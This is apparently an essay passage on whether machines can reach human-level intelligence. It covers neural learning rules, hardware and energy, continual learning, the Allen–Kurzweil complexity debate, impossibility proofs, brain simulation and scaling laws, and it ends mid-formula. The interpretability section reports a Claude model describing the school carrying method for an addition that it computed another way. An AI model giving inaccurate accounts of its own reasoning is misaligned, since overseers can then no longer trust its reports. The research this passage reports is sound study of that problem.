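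This was a good argument against the AI programs of the 1980s, but today's systems already work largely in parallel. GPT-3 produces each fragment of text by passing a signal through 96 layers in sequence. Each layer does nearly two billion multiplications, most of which can happen at the same time. A layer involves several operations in sequence, so the total is a few hundred steps rather than a hundred, but far fewer than millions. *Connectionist Models of Cognition* (Thomas and McClelland, 2022) traces neural network models of the mind to the same observation, that dense networks of simple units can solve some complex tasks in few steps.

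### How a network can organise itself

The idea that a machine could get its structure from experience is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1948 report, Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units with largely random connections. Each unit takes two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. In one version, training can set each connection to pass its signal on or block it. Turing thought that with enough units and the right training, such a network could learn to do anything a digital computer can. He proposed to test this by simulating both the network and its training on a computer.

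A year later, the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested how a brain might train itself. If neuron A repeatedly helps to make neuron B fire, the connection from A to B gets stronger. As a formula:

change in weight = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of A, y is the activity of B, and η (the Greek letter eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose neuron A fires when a dog hears a bell, and neuron B makes the dog salivate. B fires when its total input reaches 0.8, and food alone is enough to set it off. The weight of the connection from A to B starts at 0, and η is 0.2. Each time the bell and the food come together, both neurons fire, so x and y are both 1 and the weight rises by 0.2. After four pairings the weight is 0.8, and the network has learned, without instruction, to make the dog salivate at the bell alone.

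Under the simple rule, every ring of the bell from then on strengthens the connection further, without limit. Modellers prevent this by adding a term. In Erkki Oja's 1982 version, the change is η × y × (x − y × w), where w is the current weight. In the example, the increases shrink towards zero as the weight approaches 1.

Hebb's idea also implies an order, since A can only help to cause a spike in B if it fires first. Experiments in the 1990s confirmed that order matters at many synapses. In what is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the connection gets stronger if A fires just before B and weaker if it fires just after. In a common model, the effect fades by a factor of e^(−gap/20), with the gap in milliseconds, so a lead of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the maximum change and a lead of 40 gives 14%. That window is too short to link events seconds apart. In 2017, Jeff Magee and colleagues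 reported another process in the hippocampus, a brain region, that can strengthen inputs active several seconds before or after a large electrical signal in the receiving neuron.

These rules need existing connections to work on. In a developing brain, growing nerve fibres follow chemical signals to roughly the right region and form many more synapses than the adult brain will keep. Which ones survive depends partly on activity. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spikes sweep across its retinas, so that neighbouring cells fire together. This helps to arrange their connections into an orderly map, which experience then refines. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first months and found that nearly all the cells they tested in its visual cortex responded only to the other eye.

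### What a serial computer can imitate

Working in parallel affects how quickly a machine gets an answer, but not which answers it can get. A single processor can imitate a million units by computing each unit's next state in turn, storing the results, and then updating all the units together. Feldman and colleagues ran their own networks in a software simulator, which took extra time and memory.

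Speed can still decide whether a machine is useful, since a robot must notice a car in time to avoid it. But AI no longer depends on processors that do one thing at a time, because graphics chips do thousands of multiplications at once. Feldman and colleagues were more worried about wiring, because a neuron connects to thousands of others, while an output on a conventional chip of the 1980s rarely fed more than six. Modern chips avoid the problem by sending stored numbers along shared wires instead of giving every connection its own wire.

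Brooks's worry about Turing's theory is harder to settle, but it doesn't identify anything that a computer cannot do. Brain signals vary smoothly, whereas computers use digits, but if noise leaves only a few bits in each signal, a computer can represent it with more than enough precision. A computer with sensors and motors can also change its surroundings and respond to the result. Brooks may be right that a new model would bring deeper insights, but that would be a reason to change research strategy, not evidence that machines are limited.

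### Networks that set their own weights

The claim that computers can't go beyond what people design into them is roughly true of conventional programs, but neural networks are different. People choose a network's size and layout, training data, goal and learning procedure, but, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, its weights come from training.

The usual procedure is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

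new weight = old weight − η × slope

A simple example is a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 1, the right answer is 1, and the weight starts at 0.2. The output is 0.2, so the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and its slope is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. If the learning rate η is 0.1, the first step raises the weight to 0.36. The second raises it to 0.488, and further steps bring it closer to 1. For a network with billions of weights, backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers, starting from the error at the output.

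The programmers therefore don't need to know the solution. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the board game Go. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a surge of AI results in mathematics, which he treats as a preview of what AI will do to AI research. The people who built the systems behind these results could not have written the proofs into them.

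Training also supplies the learning that Bray thought was missing. In any case, he expected machines to match human performance in any specified intellectual task within a decade, leaving aside awareness. That had not happened by 2021, but the prediction shows that he mainly doubted whether a living brain could be reproduced. Furber's objection has held up less well. In 2015 no machine had convincingly passed Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Ten years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat with a human and a machine for five minutes. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. OpenAI had built it without first discovering how natural intelligence works.

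Still, a trained network organises itself less fully than a brain. It usually keeps the layout its designers gave it. Training can effectively cut a connection by moving its weight to zero, but it doesn't normally add units. The weight changes also depend on an error measured at the output, while Hebb's rule needs only the activity of two neighbouring cells.

That makes backpropagation an unlikely description of what neurons do. The error signal has to travel backwards using the same weights as the forward signal, and synapses mostly carry signals one way. Later work has narrowed the gap. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if the errors return through fixed random connections, because the forward weights adapt to them. Another method, contrastive Hebbian learning, runs the network once freely and once with the right answer imposed on its output:

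change in weight = η × (x₂ × y₂ − x₁ × y₁)

The 1s mark activity in the free run and the 2s mark activity in the corrected one. If the network was already right, the two runs match and the rule changes nothing. Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung proved in 2003 that, under certain conditions, this local rule makes the same changes as backpropagation. Nobody has established that the brain uses either method. Whether it does may not matter much for machines, since a learning rule that no neuron could follow might work just as well, or better.

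### Memory, energy and brain-like chips

In a brain, the synapses that store information also help to process it. *Perspectives in Memory Research* describes memory and processing as closely intertwined in neural networks too, because the weights do both jobs. But a graphics chip separates the two, because it keeps the weights in memory and has to fetch them for every calculation.

The delay from fetching data can be large. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 chip can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times per second, producing one fragment of text for a single user each time. Its arithmetic units could produce more than 7,000 fragments per second. Companies use most of this spare capacity by answering many users at once with each fetch. Separating memory from processing makes the machine less efficient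 but doesn't change its answers.

The same is true of energy. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over the 32-year upbringing in the previous section. If the chips that trained Grok 4 drew 700 watts each, as an H100 can, and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they used about 240 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. That is as much as 43,000 upbringings. Using a finished model takes far less energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Training also happens once for millions of users, whereas every person has to grow up separately. Energy would limit what machines can do only if developers ran short of electricity or the money to pay for it.

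Neuromorphic computers try to reduce this overhead by imitating the brain's layout. They put memory beside many small processors, which communicate by sending spikes only when there is something to send. At a debate in 2005, computer scientists and neuroscientists estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, a silicon model of the human brain would need ten square metres of chip. They were also concerned that nobody knew how to configure so many artificial neurons to do anything in particular (BCS, 2005).

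Furber's SpiNNaker machine in Manchester has a million ARM processors, and its ultimate goal, according to BCS, is to understand how natural intelligence processes information. In 2020, Oliver Rhodes and colleagues used it to simulate 77,000 neurons with 300 million synapses, about a square millimetre of cortex, in real time, which was faster than any machine had run that model before. SpiNNaker used about a tenth of the energy of a conventional supercomputer, but no less than modern graphics chips. By 2022, Anno Kurth and colleagues had run the model faster than real time on conventional processors.

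Intel's neuromorphic computer Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. Scaling it up to the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 194,000 watts, nearly 10,000 times what a brain uses. Intel says it can run its neurons 20 times faster than biological ones, which would reduce the gap to about 500 times for the same amount of activity. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a small, 370-million-weight language model to the same type of chip. In early tests it produced text up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. These savings are useful, but neuromorphic machines have not shown any intellectual ability that ordinary chips lack, and the leading AI models run on ordinary chips.

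### How much experience learning takes

People need far less data to learn than machines do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion fragments of text, or perhaps 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times as many as the child hears. The gap is similar for images. Amnon Shashua, whose company Mobileye developed a pedestrian detector for Volvo, wrote in the 2012 Nature feature that the system had learned from millions of pictures. He thought this did not matter because computers had enough memory.

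The BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023, tests how much of the gap better training can close. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, and the organisers test its grammar and language understanding, for instance on whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The 2023 winners beat models trained on trillions of words on those tests, so a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But the winners had far less general knowledge and conversational skill than a large model or a 13-year-old. In 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. Some entrants had made up for the limited text by training on it many times, and from 2025 the rules allowed only ten passes.

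Comparing word counts makes children look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they also learn by seeing, touching and asking questions, and they start with an evolved brain. A large model also learns more subjects from its trillions of words, including law, medicine and dozens of languages. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks something fundamental is missing. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Where developers can collect or generate endless practice, as in programming and mathematics, this inefficiency mostly costs money. In a new job with only a handful of examples to learn from, it can prevent a model from doing the work at all.

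### Learning after training ends

People learn throughout their lives, but most AI companies freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so telling the model about a mistake doesn't change the weights. The model can keep notes in a database or use its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. According to Transformer, the largest windows hold one to two million fragments of text. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which reflects the same weakness.

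If developers continue training a model, new learning can overwrite old knowledge because the same weights hold both. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to protect itself by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes more slowly. In large models, the damage is now usually less dramatic than the name suggests. *Thomson* (2026) describes a slow erosion of particular abilities, which is harder to notice than a collapse. However, *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more than smaller ones.

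*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of keeping a model up to date, using a small version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, and found that none worked in every setting. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. It improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Another, SDFT, trains the model while pulling it towards its own earlier answers. It was the only method to finish three unrelated tasks with every score at or above its starting level. But teaching the model recent changes to Wikipedia this way lowered its score on facts that had not changed from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. A form of reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, handled the changed facts best but did badly at predicting share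 prices, where the rewards were noisy. Larger models might behave differently.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on a varied set of problems that combine images and text, and found that it damaged earlier skills. Previous experiments, on less varied problems, had suggested that it caused little forgetting, which made it seem a possible solution.

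A language model has a set of output weights for every fragment of text it can produce. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that forgetting is concentrated in the output weights of fragments that rarely occur in the new training text. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights, without making them worse at the new material. Repairing the weights after training recovered less than 5%.

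Other groups are changing the design. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it meets surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning combines weights that change quickly with weights that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that this probably just makes a model forget a little less. The largest model tested had only about 1.3 billion weights. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported giving a model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers and letting it edit itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. This is a form of self-development, but far short of learning a profession.

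Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in both opinions. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues on his blog Interconnects that larger systems will provide something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. In late November, however, Patel (2026) still maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models are less productive because they lack basic learning capabilities, even though he now expects superintelligence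 by 2030.

Lambert's view is plausible for work that fits into a context window or a good set of notes. It is less convincing for jobs that people learn through years of practice, because much of what they learn is skill they could not write down. A machine that can acquire such skills only when its developers retrain it does not yet match a person across the full range of intellectual work. If developers remove that limit, machines will also have an advantage over brains, because developers can copy what one machine has learned to all the others.

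## First hurdle: whether minds are too complex to build

People understand computers because people designed them. Nobody designed the brain, and Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, argued that this gap in knowledge stands between fast hardware and a thinking machine. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045. In paraphrase, following a summary by AI Impacts, their argument is:

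1. A human-level machine needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically, copy brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which is unlikely.
4. Copying a brain takes more than a good scan. It also takes knowledge of how the parts behave, and that knowledge is growing too slowly.
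5. AI research is far from creating an equivalent from scratch, and is unlikely to speed up enough.
6. So there will be no human-level machine by 2045.

Allen and Greaves expect the complexity brake to slow all three routes, because each advance in understanding requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The brain is an extreme case. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes their contrast between a computer, which repeats the same few parts billions of times, and a brain, in which evolution and experience have refined every circuit individually. Kling suspects that the same brake has slowed research on cancer and on whole economies.

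Hardly anyone disputes that software matters, and Kurzweil had conceded it. The weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument is their estimate of speed. AI Impacts observes that they don't measure how fast brain science or AI is progressing, or how far each has to go. Without those measures, their argument can't support a date.

There is some reason to expect progress to slow. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on Skepticblog, contrasts two kinds of problem. Sequencing the last tenth of the human genome was about as hard as sequencing the first, so faster machines finished the job early. In speech recognition, each small gain in accuracy seemed to take far more effort than the one before, and the post suggests that understanding the brain is like that. But progress in speech recognition soon picked up again. Researchers switched to neural networks trained on recorded speech,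 and in 2017 Microsoft reported a system that got about 5% of words wrong on a standard set of telephone calls, roughly the error rate of professional transcribers. Kurzweil had made a similar point about hardware, noting that engineers moved to something else when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. Slower progress with one method need not mean slower progress toward the goal, although nobody can count on finding a better method.

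### What the genome says about the brain's design

Kurzweil also denied that the brain's design is as intricate as Allen and Greaves believed. In the reply that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) excerpts, he called it impossible for every circuit to have its own design, because the design would then take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. A rough calculation supports that figure. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, or 4.6 bytes, so a list of the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would need:

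10¹⁴ × 4.6 ≈ 460 trillion bytes

The genome is far smaller. It has 3 billion letters, and because there are four possible letters, each carries 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil rounds the size of the genome to 800 million bytes. He estimates that removing repetition reduces it to 50 million, and that about half of this, 25 million bytes or about a million lines of computer code, concerns the brain. He has also put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and at 30 to 100 million, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. By any of these figures, the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

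Kurzweil's explanation is that the genome specifies processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves. Such processes can produce order without any part of the system containing a plan of the result. In biology, for example, Turing showed in 1952 that chemicals reacting and spreading through a tissue could form a regular pattern where there was none before, as *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* recounts.

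The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design isn't in the genome. On his account, the genome is a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and the brain emerges as billions of cells use those tools and react to one another. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids active in the brain, which would come to about 12 bytes of code by Kurzweil's method. Yet biologists had to run experiments to find out what it does, because its effects depend on several other proteins. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and games must be simple.

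Kurzweil is wrong to attribute his figure of 50 million bytes to lossless compression, which discards nothing. The best programs for compressing DNA still need about 1.6 bits per letter, or some 600 million bytes for the genome. A different calculation does give a number close to his. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8.2% of the human genome, which suggests that the rest can change without much harm, and 8.2% of the genome's 750 million bytes is about 60 million.

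Whether this limits the brain's design depends on what else goes into a brain. A complete description of everything that determined the brain would also be a description of the brain, so:

information in the brain ≤ genome + egg cell + laws of physics + experience + chance

Kurzweil counts only the genome, and Myers is right that the other terms can add a great deal. The Skepticblog post likewise objects that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments with kittens illustrate this.

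But a designer doesn't have to supply all of this information. The information that comes from chance probably matters least. When Daniel Witvliet and colleagues mapped the nervous systems of eight genetically identical worms in 2021, about 40% of the connections between pairs of cells were not consistent from worm to worm, yet all eight worms functioned. Experience matters a lot, but Kurzweil replied to Allen that AI systems can learn from experience too. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador supports the core of Kurzweil's claim, describing the brain's wiring diagram as compressed through a "genomic bottleneck". He also stresses how much animals rely on innate structure, so the tens of millions of bytes that get through may be very valuable.

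This answers the claim that every circuit needs its own design, but it doesn't make the design easy to find. There are 2 to the power of 480 million different strings of 60 million bytes, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce one that works. Kurzweil himself accepts that nobody can read the design off the genome. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of its functions. But he had also called predicting a protein's shape an essential first step, and in November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did that accurately for most of the proteins in a blind test. It had learned from known protein structures, without its makers first working out how proteins fold.

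### Limits in principle

Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might happen eventually. Other arguments, if correct, would mean that understanding or building a mind is much further off, or impossible.

One argument begins with a program that Turing (1950) wrote for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs, even in a thousand years, to predict the output for an untried number. At two seconds each, a person could try about 16 billion of the 10¹⁶ possible inputs in that time, or fewer than two in a million.

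Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, treat this as a bet against describing the brain mathematically, since a brain has far more inputs and processes them in far more complicated ways. They accept that scanners help, because measuring the inside of a machine rules out many hypotheses, and that supercomputers can test thousands of hypotheses per second. But they think there are too many possible equations for either to make much difference. In 2013 the European Commission gave the Human Brain Project €1 billion to build a model of the brain, but the project had to scale back its aims after other scientists criticized it.

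Turing himself was defending machine intelligence against the argument that humans can't be machines because nobody can write down the rules they follow. His program showed that something can follow exact rules that no observer can find. If he was right, working out a mind's rules from its behaviour is hopeless, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building a different machine that behaves as well.

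In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) speculates that there may be a "complexity conundrum", in which a more intelligent mind always needs a more complicated brain but can never grasp anything as complex as that brain. People would then never understand the brain, and a superintelligence would never understand itself. Gros calls this a handwaving question and gives a reason to doubt the conundrum. Humans have so few genes that a few hundred working principles might be enough for a basic understanding of the brain.

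The conundrum assumes that a single mind must do the understanding. No engineer understands every part of a modern processor, but thousands can design one by dividing up the work and using software to check it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a stronger claim, that some concepts may be beyond anyone with an IQ below 250. That number has little meaning, because IQ ranks people against each other and nobody has scored so high. Gros accepts that even if the conundrum holds, people could reach human-level AI by trial and error or brute-force copying. He thinks the conundrum would rule out a singularity, since it would hold back intelligences at every level, but he doesn't explain why superintelligent machines could not use trial and error too.

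Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further. They maintain that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, an argument they first published in 2022. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their reasoning as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, and no such model is mathematically possible for complex systems. Their behaviour depends on a long history rather than on the last step or two, and averaging over that history loses information. Even a good approximation fails, because its errors grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a thousand doubles at every step, after ten steps it is about as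 large as the thing being measured.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that no known mathematics can do the job. To show that no possible mathematics could, they would need a proof like Turing's that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They don't have one. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith had already said that the necessary advance would be greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." He was judging how likely the advance is, not proving it mathematically impossible.

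Their demand for exact prediction is also too strict. If a simulation of someone's brain drifted away from the original, so that after a minute the two were thinking about different things, it would fail to predict that person but could still be an intelligent mind. Weather simulations drift in the same way and still produce realistic weather. Rapaport adds that people get by with partial and inaccurate models of the world, so a machine might too.

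Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim, that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared three months after their book. It made plenty of mistakes, and "any given conversation" is a demanding standard, but developers had clearly begun to collect the data. *Show Notes for Episode 3*, a summary of a podcast interview, gives Landgrebe's position that language models absorb surface regularities and sound intelligent without grasping meaning. That may be true, but it is a weaker objection if the question is what a machine can do.

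In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered an actual proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer with perfect data on how people behave in different situations. The engineer's learning method must find, in a reasonable time, a program A that satisfies:

probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ all behaviours) + ε

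The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin above it. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a question and a person might give 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that.

The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples from an unknown source and must decide whether some short program predicts the source perfectly or no short program beats guessing. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The engineer's learning method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, because if it found a program that beat guessing on the examples, a perfect program would have to exist. So, if most computer scientists are right, the engineer has no such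 method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" rather than human-like minds.

Michael Guerzhoy described a gap in the proof later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. Perfect-vs-Chance allows any source of examples, including very contrived ones, but an AI developer needs a method that works on human behaviour, which might have patterns that make it much easier to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system finds easily.

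Guerzhoy's objection is convincing because a problem can be intractable in general while the cases that matter are solvable. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The theorem also sets a very low standard for success. Language models choose plausible human replies far more often than guessing would, and developers trained them in months. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get larger, but it suggests that human behaviour is not one of the intractable cases.

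### How far copying has got

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that people might not need to understand the brain if they can copy it, because scanning lets them simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply. In an analogy quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts function together.

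A 2017 study of a computer chip helps to separate the two positions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. For instance, they disabled the transistors one at a time and found some that only one of three video games needed. A neuroscientist might have mistaken these for transistors specialized for that game. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram and could record every signal, but their methods did not reveal how the chip processed instructions. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes from this that complete data on a system's structure does not reveal what the system computes.

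However, the chip they studied was itself a copy. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon, traced the wiring and simulated every transistor, and the simulation ran the games. They could copy the chip, even though later attempts to analyze it failed, because they already knew how a transistor behaves, and scientists don't yet understand neurons that well.

Work on animals shows how much this matters. In 1986, John White and colleagues published the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A volunteer project later set out to simulate the whole animal. *OpenWorm* proposed a variant of Turing's test for it, in which judges would try to tell the simulated worm from a real one. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons of living worms one at a time and found that signals did not spread as expected from the wiring,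 partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapses with. No simulation yet reproduces everything a worm does, but a 2024 simulation by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues, with 136 of the neurons and a virtual body, wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag.

The fruit fly's brain is the largest animal brain with a complete wiring diagram. The FlyWire consortium published a diagram of a female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025, researchers released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord with about 166,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's wiring into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule for firing. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and extending the mouthparts to feed. But its neurons don't fire until stimulated, and it has no hormones,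 hunger or learning. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected the model to a virtual fly that walks and grooms itself, using separate software to turn the model's output into leg movements.

Training can replace some of the missing knowledge. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues knew the wiring of part of the fly's visual system but not how strongly its neurons respond, so they used machine learning to find values that made the network good at detecting motion. The model's predictions of real neurons' activity matched the findings of 26 earlier studies. This is the best evidence against Allen and Greaves's claim about copying. It suggests that people may not have to measure every detail of a circuit if they know its wiring and purpose.

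For mammals, the maps cover only fragments. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This is about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain. A similar map of human cortex, from 2024, takes up 1.4 million gigabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution a complete scan would need:

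1.2 million × 1.4 million gigabytes ≈ 1.7 trillion gigabytes

Simulations can be much bigger than the maps, because their builders fill in the wiring from averages. In November 2025, a team that included researchers from the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has about 9 million neurons, each with a realistic branching shape, and 26 billion synapses, and runs about 32 times slower than a real cortex. It doesn't include learning or the chemicals that change a brain's general state, such as dopamine, and it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

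Wenlian Lu and colleagues had already simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips. They based the connections on brain scans far too coarse to show individual synapses. The model reproduced patterns of blood flow recorded from a resting person and responded to pictures in a visual task, but it can't hold a conversation. A simulation can therefore have the right number of neurons without having a person's abilities. Allen and Greaves's caution about copying the brain has held up well.

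### Building without understanding

Turing had proposed a way around this problem in his 1950 paper. He guessed that a program able to imitate a person in conversation would take up about 10⁹ bits. He could write about 1,000 bits a day, so sixty programmers working at his rate would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. To save time, he suggested writing a simple program, like the mind of a child, and teaching it. He added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

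Developers of large language models work in a similar way. They design the training procedure but not the skills that result, and they have no theory of how people use language from which they could work out the weights. Programmers often use machine learning because they lack such a theory. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that they turn to it when they realise they don't know how they themselves do something, such as sorting photographs.

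They then have to investigate the finished model almost as a biologist would. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimates the rough size of the answer. Another works out that the last digit must be 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

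Lindsey has since reported, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has made better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, though it doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard. Researchers can read every weight in a model and rerun any experiment exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, so their difficulty is good evidence that the complexity brake is real, at least for understanding.

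But the same models undermine the premise that Allen and Greaves relied on most. They wrote that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". Developers have since created software that converses, writes programs and proves theorems without such an understanding. These systems still fall short of human level, and the abilities they lack, such as lasting learning on the job, may require a theory of cognition. However, nobody has shown why training could produce mathematical reasoning but not those abilities, so sceptics need a more specific argument than complexity.

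Allen and Greaves's other claims have held up better. Software matters as well as hardware, the brain remains poorly understood, and copying one is still a distant prospect. They discussed building an equivalent from scratch in the least detail, but that route has turned out to be the fastest. Whether it reaches human level by 2045 depends on how AI systems perform, and the slow progress of brain science is little evidence either way.

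Without a theory, developers have to rely on trial and error, which requires telling success from failure and so works best where answers are easy to check. Trial and error also gives little warning of where a method will stop working. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest efficiency that any such engine could reach. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for neural networks, so people have to judge their limits from what happens as developers make them larger and train them for longer.

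## Second hurdle, part one: whether ability appears at a threshold, and how close present systems are

If ability grows steadily with computing power, developers can roughly estimate from past models how far they are from human level. But if important skills appear only when a network passes some threshold, developers could see little progress for years and then reach human level almost without warning.

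### Scaling laws

The best evidence for steady growth comes from training error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its "loss" is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of about 2, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

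In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, C, as long as the network and its training text grow in step:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by the same proportion, about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes a million times the compute.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in 2022 by separating the number of weights, N, from the number of fragments of training text, D:

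loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

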